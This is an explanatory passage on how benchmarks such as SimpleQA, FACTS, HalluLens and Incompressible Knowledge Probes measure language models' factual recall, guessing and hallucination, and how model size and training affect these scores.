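Most later reports give accuracy alone. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), for example, cites a rise from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on a revised SimpleQA, but gives no figures for wrong answers or abstentions. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it gives no credit for abstaining, so a model can raise its score by guessing. Kalai and colleagues later used SimpleQA to test how such grading affects guessing.

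In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised the test, cutting it to 1,000 questions, and ranked models by the F-score, which they call F1. Epoch AI, an independent research group, separately runs the same questions under the same name but reports accuracy instead. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has followed each question with an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty.

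Epoch AI made this change because models differed in how often they declined to answer. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences in their accuracy therefore partly reflected how often they guessed. Epoch AI tried nine instructions on 12 models before choosing one. Across the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

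The instruction pushes the guess rate *g* in the *k*-and-*g* model close to 100%, so accuracy mostly measures *k*, the share of answers that the model knows, plus a few lucky guesses. Here *k* includes answers that a cautious model would normally withhold. But the score no longer shows what the model does when an ordinary user asks a question without encouraging a guess, and training the model to admit ignorance would not raise the score.

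F1 gives some credit for abstaining, but it mixes knowledge and guessing, which can hide large differences. The table shows two pairs of models that Haas and colleagues tested using the bare questions.

| Model | F1 | Accuracy | Not attempted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.2 | 27.8% | 3.1% | 69.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.3 | 19.2% | 64.5% | 16.3% |
| o4-mini | 23.4 | 23.0% | 3.5% | 73.5% |
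| GPT-5 Mini | 24.6 | 17.3% | 59.6% | 23.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 have equal F1 scores, but Gemini has clearly higher accuracy and gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Epoch AI's method is better for finding out which model stores more facts. Readers who want to know how often a model will mislead them need the shares of wrong answers and abstentions, not just F1 or accuracy.

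### Faulty answer keys

Scores on a fixed test depend on the accuracy of its answer key. To estimate the error rate in SimpleQA, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader rejected 56 of the answers. Wei and colleagues examined these by hand. They attributed 15 to mistakes by the grader and 13 to mistakes by the trainer. The other 28, about 3% of the 1,000, came from faulty questions. One question asked for a distance without saying whether by road or by air. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, but reputable sources disagreed about the date. A third asked for the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had shown it in both 2014 and 2015.

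Haas and colleagues removed a larger share, discarding 145 (12%) of the 1,218 questions for which they compared sources, mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. This figure probably overstates the error rate in the full set, because the researchers had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. Questions with a wrong answer key are more likely to be in that group, since the grader marks the true answer as incorrect. Any benchmark that selects questions because models fail them, including the original SimpleQA, tends to collect faulty questions in this way.

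Repetition was a bigger problem than wrong answers. SimpleQA included 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and several about the vehicle registration codes of Indian districts. Haas and colleagues kept at most one question per source page, which removed 1,231 questions, and then deleted others that closely resembled each other. They also balanced the topics and types of answer. They removed another 809 questions, regardless of quality, because the source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content.

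They changed the grading too. The original key gave Edinburgh Castle's 2018 visitor count as 2,111,578, and the grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532. The new key gives an acceptable range for such numbers. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The new grader also ignores irrelevant details and counts a response as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one.

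Finally, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, and Gemini's F1 dropped to 55.6. Average scores on the new test were almost the same as on the old one, because the repairs made it easier and the selection made it harder. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, perhaps because it was one of the three models whose failures guided the selection. The new test is cleaner, but its scores still depend on how hard its designers chose to make it.

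Bang and colleagues found worse faults in TruthfulQA, an older set of questions about popular misconceptions. Of the answers from a large Llama model that the usual multiple-choice scoring had marked wrong, they found that more than 200, equal to about a quarter of the test, may have been correct. When asked what "WIKI" stands for, for example, the model replied that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki". The answer key has it standing for nothing. Another answer in the key, that recreational cannabis is illegal throughout Asia, was false for a time after Thailand decriminalised the drug. They judged SimpleQA more favourably. They also reviewed HaluEval 2.0, which measures hallucination in five subject areas but not how often a model refuses to answer.

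### Larger models know more, but don't always guess less

In *Chinese SimpleQA*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) applied OpenAI's method to 3,000 questions in Chinese and tested more than 40 models. Within most families, larger models did better. The Qwen2.5 family, tested at six sizes, shows this clearly. The table gives each model's size in billions of weights, with guess rates calculated from the other columns.

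| Qwen2.5 size | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.1% | 14.6% | 74.3% | 84% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 12.8% | 71.0% | 85% |
| 7 | 26.6% | 9.9% | 63.5% | 87% |
| 14 | 35.4% | 9.6% | 55.0% | 85% |
| 32 | 38.8% | 11.1% | 50.1% | 82% |
| 72 | 48.4% | 7.1% | 44.5% | 86% |

The share of correct answers more than quadrupled between the smallest model and the largest. The largest gave fewer wrong answers because it had memorised more of the answers, but when it lacked an answer, it was about as likely to guess as the smallest. He and colleagues observe that small models usually abstain on more questions, but there are also more questions that small models can't answer. Other families showed no common pattern. The guess rate rose from 67% to 89% between the smallest and largest InternLM2.5 models, and fell from 97% to 92% in the Yi-1.5 family.

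The score also depends on which culture's facts the test covers. Doubao-pro-32k, a Chinese model, ranked 12th on SimpleQA but 2nd on the Chinese test. Its F-score on questions about Chinese culture was 61.8, compared with 25.2 for GPT-4. Model size and training also affect the score. Training models to be helpful chatbots lowered most of their scores, by 47% for Baichuan2-7B, so a chatbot may show less knowledge than the model it started from.

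Search greatly reduced the advantage of larger models. Without it, GPT-4o's F-score was 42.4 points higher than Qwen2.5-3B's. When He and colleagues gave both models search results for the same questions, the gap shrank to 9.3 points.

### Memory and search in the FACTS suite

Google's FACTS suite tests memory and search separately. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues began with questions that many users had shown interest in, and kept those whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They discarded any question that at least one of five open models could answer without search. Human annotators checked the rest, leaving 2,104 questions. One question is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.

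The search test has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. Many require several facts. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model must first identify. The table shows accuracy for six of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

| Model | Memory only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
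| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |

Across all 15 models, accuracy ranged from 15.8% to 76.4% on the memory test, but only from 60.0% to 83.8% on the search test. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure the benefit of search. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the difference is less than a point, which may only mean that the search questions are harder. The Chinese results are better evidence of the effect of search because the questions were the same. Haas and colleagues also report that models with search tools get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified.

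Claude 4.5 Opus scored 33 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory, but 9 points above it with search. A memory score is therefore a poor guide to which model to use when search is available.

### Current standings

No single table gives a reliable ranking for late 2026. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a table of published results on the original SimpleQA, put Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 first with 74.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 69.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 54.0%, GPT-5 with 51.3% and DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking with 28.0%. The best model in OpenAI's 2024 tests scored 42.7%, so recall has improved a great deal in little more than a year.

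Another site, LLM Stats, ranks DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first, with 97.1%. The models' developers reported all 44 of the site's scores. Two closely related DeepSeek models are very unlikely to differ by 69 points in stored knowledge, so the higher score most likely comes from a test that allowed search. If about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, 97% is also close to the highest meaningful score.

Epoch AI's results are the safest to compare with each other, because Epoch now runs every model with the same questions, instruction and grader. It retired its earlier scores when it changed the instruction. A score from before August 2026 may differ from a later one only because the model used to decline more often.

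### Leakage and two ways to prevent it

Anyone can download SimpleQA with its answers, so they can end up in the web text that developers use to train models. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on questions or answers from SimpleQA Verified. Such leakage is hard to prove on a test of recall, because a high score is supposed to come from memory.

One remedy is to keep questions secret. Half of the FACTS memory questions are private, and Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts data science competitions, runs the tests. Jackson and colleagues compared results on public and private questions for AA-Omniscience. Private questions protect a test while they stay private, but outsiders can't check their answers for errors.

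The other remedy is to write new questions for every test. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) uses a program that fills a database with imaginary companies and leases, turns the entries into documents, and asks models about them. A new set of documents makes any leaked answers useless. But because the model reads the documents during the test, the method measures reading rather than stored knowledge. Roig found that models good at finding facts in the documents could still make up facts that weren't there.

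### How HalluLens writes new questions

HalluLens, which Bang and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, regenerates questions about real facts. Its short-answer test, PreciseWikiQA, works like this:

1. A program sorts about 45,000 good-quality Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central they are in the network of links. Central pages probably cover topics that appear more often in training data.
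2. It picks 500 pages at random from each group, and one section from each page.
3. A language model writes a question that the section can answer. One example is who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951.
4. In a separate step, a language model answers the question from the section. If the section doesn't contain the answer, the program asks for another question.
5. The model under test answers all 5,000 questions without seeing the pages, and a grader decides whether it refused and, if not, whether it was right.

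Even with new questions, a model's scores were stable, varying by about one percentage point on average over three runs. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the automatic answer keys and found 2.8% wrong, close to OpenAI's estimated error rate for its human-written ones. PreciseWikiQA ranked models in a similar order to SimpleQA, which suggests that the two tests measure much the same thing.

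Regenerating the questions makes it useless to memorise an answer key. A model can still do well by memorising Wikipedia. This is by design, because the test is about facts that models have probably seen. A high score therefore reflects a large store of facts.

Bang and colleagues call every refusal on this test a "false refusal" because the answer was in the training data. That seems too harsh, since a model may have been trained on a page without memorising the answer. Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the questions and got about half of the rest wrong, so many of its refusals were probably sensible.

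HalluLens also tests long answers with LongWiki, which checks each claim against Wikipedia alone. Models refused far less often on this test, partly because it leaves out the most obscure pages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 23% of the LongWiki prompts. GPT-4o did best, with 71% of its claims supported.

### Questions about things that do not exist

The third test uses questions about invented things. A model can't have stored any facts about them, so the test measures only whether it describes them anyway. The test has two parts.

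For one part, the researchers combined pieces of real names into new ones and checked that the new names were not in the source database. They made 2,000 names each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. One prompt is about an animal called "Penapis lusitanica".

For the other part, language models generated fictional names for businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Models often recognise names they made up themselves, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. The researchers then ran a web search and kept only names with no match, which gave 1,950 prompts over three rounds.

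If a response treats the thing as real, HalluLens counts it as a "false acceptance". The grader agreed with human judges in about 95% of cases. The table gives results for all 13 models, which date from 2024 or earlier. The first four columns of figures come from PreciseWikiQA, and the guess rate is again calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong when it answered | Guess rate | Accepted mixed names | Accepted made-up businesses, events and products |
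|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 83% | 48% | 9% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30% | 52% | 37% | 26% | 41% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 32% | 57% | 27% | 17% | 11% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 20% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 17% | 8% | 81% | 91% | 95% | 78% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24% | 1% | 76% | 99% | 91% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 23% | 76% | 72% | 59% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 26% | 19% | 68% | 74% | 61% | 21% |
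| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 14% | 85% | 84% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18% | 16% | 78% | 80% | 48% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18% | 64% | 51% | 23% | 69% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19% | 57% | 56% | 30% | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 4% | 45% | 91% | 66% | 19% |

Within each family, larger models of the same version answered more of the real questions correctly. How often models accepted invented names was less consistently related to size. Averaged over the two parts, the acceptance rate was 13%, 24% and 7% for the three sizes of Llama 3.1, and about 40% for both Gemma models.

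The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters show how much a change in training can affect results at a fixed size. Llama-3.3 got 40% of the real questions right, compared with 30% for Llama-3.1, but it also refused far less, and its wrong answers rose from 18% to 40% of all questions. On average it accepted 41% of the invented names, up from 24%. A report that gave only accuracy would have left out the increases in wrong answers and accepted names.

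### Do invented names measure real ignorance?

Models that guess more often about real facts also tend to accept more invented names. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between guess rate on PreciseWikiQA and average acceptance rate for invented names is about 0.86 (1 would mean the same order). So the invented-name test picks up a general habit of guessing. It is especially good at identifying models such as the two from Mistral, which will describe almost anything they are asked about.

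It is less reliable for comparing how readily two particular models guess. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku accepted similar shares of the invented names on average, 42% and 40%. But on real questions that they failed to answer correctly, GPT-4o guessed 91% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 23%.

Part of the reason may be that people seldom ask about things that don't exist. They more often ask for an obscure detail about a real person or place, and the model recognises the name but hasn't learned the detail. A model could learn to answer cautiously when a name is unfamiliar and still invent a birth date for a minor politician.

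The mixed names have a different weakness because their parts are real and carry information. When asked about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", a Claude model replied that it was a flowering plant native to Mexico and that it could say nothing more with confidence. This answer is wrong but much more cautious than a page of invented details about the plant, yet both would get the same yes-or-no grade for acceptance. All 13 models accepted mixed names more often than made-up businesses, events and products, perhaps because the mixed names look so much like real ones.

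Models can also pass for the wrong reason. The Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so their low acceptance rate for medicines doesn't mean they recognised the fakes. A better test would mix invented species and medicines with real but obscure ones, and ask about all of them in the same words. A model would then do well only if it could tell the real ones from the invented ones.

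A model needs a good deal of knowledge about animals to recognise that a name matches no known animal. Knowledge isn't enough, though, since GPT-4o answered the most real questions correctly and still accepted two-thirds of the mixed names. A low acceptance rate is good evidence that a model won't describe just anything a user names. But to measure how often it guesses about real things, a tester still has to ask about real things and count wrong answers and refusals separately.

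## Two 2026 experiments on model size and memorised facts

Larger models usually scored higher on the tests described so far, but most of those tests compared only a few sizes from each developer. Two experiments in 2026 covered a much wider range of sizes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asked 201 models questions that ranged from famous facts to very obscure ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models to list scholarly references. Both found that larger models recall more and that rare facts are harder to recall. The results help show how much of a higher factuality score comes from a larger memory, and how useful that memory is to users.

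### Why arbitrary facts take up room

A model has to store facts such as the year a particular museum opened separately, because no general procedure produces them. Addition is different because one procedure works for every sum, so a model can add two numbers it has never seen together. Each separately stored fact takes up a minimum amount of space. Li notes that if a founding year could be any of about 500 years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and nine such answers can distinguish 512 possibilities.

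Li cites two estimates of how much a model can hold. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used made-up facts to estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (another word for a weight). John Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters would have room for roughly 220 million founding years if it stored nothing else. Real models also need room for vocabulary, grammar and reasoning skills.

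When a model lacks the capacity to store every fact, it loses rare facts first. Smith and colleagues explain this with a theory called superposition, in which a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to represent them, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. Seeing a fact more often in training strengthens its signal, so a common fact stands out from the interference while a rare one may not. A larger model has more directions, which reduces the interference and makes some rarer facts recoverable. Smith and colleagues use this theory to motivate their formula, but don't claim that their data prove the theory.

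Recall seems to depend on the frequency of the particular fact, which can be rare even when its subject is famous. For example, almost every mention of a famous bridge includes its name, but few include the year it opened. Li compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about their founding years, and measured each subject's prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. From the most obscure group of subjects to the most prominent, correct answers rose from 30% to 73% for names, but only from 26% to 47% for years.

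At a given level of prominence, the models were especially poor at recalling the founding years of towns and better at recalling those of academic journals. Li suggests that a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia page, while citations constantly repeat information about journals. Li had no access to the models' training data and inferred this from which questions they answered correctly. The explanation still suggests that the original SimpleQA, with its many questions about Colombian municipalities, tested an unusually hard type of fact.

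### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test has 1,400 questions, with 200 in each of seven tiers. Each of the first six tiers corresponds to a reference model, and a question belongs to the tier of the weakest model that answers it correctly. The seventh tier contains questions that all six models get wrong.

| Tier | Reference model | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? (Oslo) |
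| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? (Edward Elgar) |
| 3 | Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | When was Hunan Normal University founded? (1938) |
| 4 | Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? (1980) |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | about 1 trillion | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? (1810) |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? (2006) |
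| 7 | none | – | In what country is Tadekho Hill? (Canada) |

GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the two easiest tiers. It rarely managed to write harder ones, so Li drew most of those from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and from records of computer scientists' publications. When a question is about a computer scientist, the model has to give the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. The field alone earns half a point.

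An automated check later removed 89 questions, nearly all because a name could refer to more than one person or thing. A model's score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers.

To relate accuracy to size, Li used 93 open models, whose developers publish the weights, so that anyone can count them. The models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The fitted line is:

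- accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The fitted line gives an accuracy of about 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters, 54% for one with 80 billion and 70% for one with 800 billion. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The R² is 0.91, so the line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among the models.

Many of the largest models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the parameters for each piece of text. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number of active parameters (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This fits the idea that facts are spread across the whole model.

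### No detectable gain over time

Li also tested whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are consistent with no gain.

By contrast, other researchers have reported a trend they call the "densing law", in which the model size needed for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months. If that trend applied to Li's questions, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

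The next table compares Li's test with four other benchmarks, using scores that the models' developers published. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

| Benchmark | Open models compared | R² with log of size | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's test | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |
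| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |

Better training has let small models catch up on tests that involve reasoning, but it has done little or nothing for the recall of obscure facts. Although the SimpleQA figures come from only ten models, they suggest that ranking open models by SimpleQA accuracy is largely the same as ranking them by size.

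### The filter that builds in part of the trend

Some of the close fit in Li's test comes from how the questions were chosen. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which removed about 15% of the candidates. Li argues that such questions tend to be ambiguous or have faulty answers. That is probably true of many, but the rule also removes valid questions where a small model has memorised a fact that a larger one hasn't.

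For example, suppose that a weak and a strong reference model each get half of 100 questions right by luck. On average, both are right on 25, both are wrong on 25, only the strong one is right on 25, and only the weak one is right on 25. Dropping the last group leaves 75 questions, on which the strong model scores 67% and the weak one 33%, although both were only guessing.

Sorting the questions into tiers also pushes the reference models' results towards a straight line. Under the sorting rule, Qwen2.5-0.5B should get about one of the seven tiers right, Qwen2.5-7B two, and so on up to Kimi K2.5 with five. Accuracy should therefore rise by about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size between the smallest and largest of these five open models. The slope for all 93 models is almost the same, at 16 points.

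The other 88 models could still have departed from this line. If the reference models had got a question right only by luck, larger models in general would have no advantage on it. The trend is therefore real, but the filter and the tiers probably make it look steadier than it would on unselected questions. Li's main check left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the rest. This can't reveal the effect of the filter, because the questions stay the same. The SimpleQA result is more reassuring, since nobody chose those questions to favour larger models.

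Li also left some open models out of the 93 because they refused too many questions or because later training had damaged their performance. In the set of 100 models used for the analysis over time, size alone gave an R² of 0.82.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, re-examined the first version of the study. They judged 9.4% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. The finding of no gain over time held in every variation they tried, including when they removed the open reference models from the fit.

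The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5, a closed model, has 9.7 trillion parameters. Correcting the scoring and removing the faulty questions lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised paper gives 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. In a reply to the critique, Li accepted that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

### Size predicts knowledge better than it predicts guessing

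Li's score counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so it can understate how many facts a model has stored if the model refuses often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. The newer model may well have stored as many facts as the older one, but the test can't show whether it did.

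Li also calculated how often models gave a wrong answer instead of refusing when they failed a question in the three hardest tiers. This is the guess rate *g* from the *k*-and-*g* model. It was 89–97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. Among OpenAI's models, it was 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and 3–4% for the small versions of GPT-5.

As in the SimpleQA and HalluLens results, then, size mainly affects *k*, while *g* depends much more on how the developer trained the model.

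### Ten references on every topic

Smith and colleagues tested a different kind of recall by asking each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics covered six subject areas and ranged from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". They used the number of works on a topic in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, as a measure of how often it appears in training data. These counts run from 32 to 8.6 million.

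A service called SourceVerify looked for each reference in online databases and compared the title, authors, year, place of publication and identifier. A matching field adds to the score, a contradicted one subtracts the same amount, and a field the model left out doesn't count. Suppose a reference has the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no identifier. The weights are 0.25 for the title, 0.20 for the authors and 0.15 each for the journal and the year, so the score is (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 0.60. Another model, Kimi K2, then judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. A partly relevant reference keeps half its score, which would be 0.30 in this example.

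The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3-8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic.

Larger models recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

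The instructions asked for exactly ten references and no commentary, so a model could not say that it knew only four or mark the ones it was unsure of. Only one of the 912 combinations of model and topic produced a refusal. Like Epoch AI's "guessing game" instruction for SimpleQA Verified, this prompt shows what models can recall when pushed to answer, but gives little evidence of how often they would invent a reference if they were free to stop. It is especially demanding on the rarest topic, where ten references would be nearly a third of the 32 works that OpenAlex lists.

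Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and declares a financial interest in it. The other four authors checked the service against human judgement, excluding Smith's ratings. Its results matched human judgement in 94% of cases. It never passed an invented reference as real, but it failed to confirm 11% of the real ones. The real references it failed to confirm all contained some mistake. If references with mistakes are harder to trace on obscure topics, the grading could make models look somewhat worse on those topics than they are.

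### A formula for size and frequency

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of 16 "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text. Here *P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of works on the topic:

- quality = *σ*(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

The function *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula gives sensible results only if *P* is in billions. With *P* = 8,000,000,000 instead of 8, the predicted quality would be almost exactly 1 for every topic.

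For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with 1,000 works, the logarithms are 0.90 and 3, so *z* = 1.34 + 1.38 − 5.19 = −2.47, and the predicted quality is 0.08. The table gives the results for two model sizes and two topics.

| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

A model about 50 times larger does much better on both topics but still does far worse on the rarer one. Because 1.48 is about 3.2 times 0.46, making a model ten times larger has the same predicted effect as making the topic about 1,600 times more common.

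Individual results vary widely around these averages. Size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in quality, and adding the topic's frequency brings the formula's total to 60%. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 across the topics and Qwen3-8B averaged 0.05, although they are the same size. Differences in training data or methods presumably explain much of such gaps. The study didn't vary how often a topic appeared in training while holding everything else constant, so it can't prove that higher frequency causes better recall.

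Even so, the two experiments support each other. They used different questions and graders, and Smith and colleagues didn't remove the cases that went against the trend. In both, steady improvement required multiplying the model's size, so each added parameter helped less as models grew.

### The right subject with the wrong details

Recognising a subject is easier than recalling exact facts about it, and *KGHaluBench* tests both. Its subjects are people, places and works picked at random from Wikidata. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three details, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic check compares the response with a description of the subject, and if they match well enough, a second check looks for the three details.

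Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% of attempted responses didn't match the subject, compared with 12% among large proprietary models. The share of requested details that were wrong or missing fell much less, from about 52% to 27%. About 40% of the large proprietary models' responses had exactly one wrong or missing detail.

This pattern can make the remaining errors harder to notice, because a reader is more likely to spot a biography of the wrong person than one wrong birthplace in an otherwise accurate biography. However, some of the failures are omissions rather than false statements, and the first check agreed with human judges only 79% of the time.

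The benchmark is also weaker evidence about size than the two experiments, because companies don't disclose the size of their proprietary models. Among open models of known size, training clearly mattered too. Llama-3.3-70B failed to match the subject in 27% of its attempts, and Qwen2.5-72B in 55%.

### Limited memory and false claims

Xu, Guo and colleagues set a mathematical limit on what a model with too little memory can do in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (October 2026). They imagine a very large set of plausible claims, of which a small random selection is true. The model is trained on every true claim. It then scores each claim and accepts as true any that score above a chosen threshold. Because the true claims are chosen at random, the model can't work out which ones are true and has to rely on memory.

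Let *R* be the information that the scores carry per true claim, *α* the share of true claims accepted and *β* the share of false claims accepted. As true claims become a vanishingly small share of the whole set, the limit is:

- *β* ≥ exp(−(*R* + *h*(*α*)) / *α*)

Here *h*(*α*) = −*α* ln *α* − (1 − *α*) ln(1 − *α*), which is zero when the model accepts every true claim. A model that does this with 2 bits per true claim must also accept at least a quarter of the false ones. For a question about someone's birthday, that is about 91 of the 364 wrong dates. With 10 bits, the minimum falls to about one false claim in a thousand.

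A model can partly make up for limited memory by accepting fewer claims. If the model with 2 bits rejects half of the true claims it saw in training, the minimum share of false claims it accepts falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 64.

This limit applies even to facts that training covered fully, unlike the singleton theorem, which concerns facts that appear only once in the training data. But the setting is highly idealised, because real facts are partly predictable and a chatbot writes answers, which is more complicated than accepting or rejecting claims from a list.

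Xu and colleagues also show that learning general rules competes with storing facts when total information is limited. They trained small models on an artificial world with facts about family-like relations and rules for combining them, such as "if Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, then Carol is Alice's grandmother". At a fixed model size, adding rules made the models accept more false facts. This effect was weaker in larger models.

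It is unclear how much this matters for commercial models. In Li's data, recall at a fixed model size did not clearly decline over the years when reasoning improved.

### Models also memorise their own mistakes

Training can also make a model memorise falsehoods. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, November 2026) studies a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and training makes the whole text more likely if the answer is correct. Suppose the model is asked for the highest mountain. It writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". Training then makes the false statement more likely along with the answer.

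Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on two sets of factual questions. They collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and tested whether the model became more likely to choose its own false statement later in training. The rate at which models chose these statements rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. It rose by only 0.17 points for false statements from questions not used in training, so a general change in the models' behaviour can't explain the result.

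Taking a statement back made almost no difference to how well the model remembered it. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions. Models also became about 7 percentage points less likely, on average, to abstain on these false statements.

An increase of about 5 points on a multiple-choice test doesn't mean that 5% more of a chatbot's ordinary answers will be false. But the models also became more likely to write the false statements, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to the multiple-choice format. Rewarding correct answers could therefore raise a benchmark score while adding false facts that the benchmark doesn't test. Developers might avoid some of this by checking the reasoning as well as the answer.

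### Is a better memory a better model?

One could argue that a higher score gained by memorising more facts doesn't mean higher quality. If a developer makes a model larger and changes nothing else, the new version answers more questions correctly but may be just as likely to invent an answer when it doesn't know one. The Qwen2.5 models showed this pattern on Chinese SimpleQA. A user who asks about a fact neither model has memorised is no better off with the larger one.

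The argument is right about what accuracy fails to measure, but calling memory a trick would go too far. Users want correct answers, and a model that has stored an answer doesn't need to guess. At the same guess rate, a model that has memorised more facts also makes fewer errors, which is a real improvement.

Stored knowledge can also help a model use a search engine. Jackson and colleagues, of the testing company Artificial Analysis, point out that a model has to understand the acronyms in a request before it can search efficiently. A model that misreads an acronym may search for the wrong thing and then summarise the results accurately. A model that knows more can also answer some questions without searching, which saves time and money.

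How much a model needs to have memorised to search well is less clear. In the FACTS suite, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast had very low memory scores, yet both answered about two-thirds of the search questions correctly. Moderate knowledge may be enough to search for most things, and memorising many obscure facts may add little.

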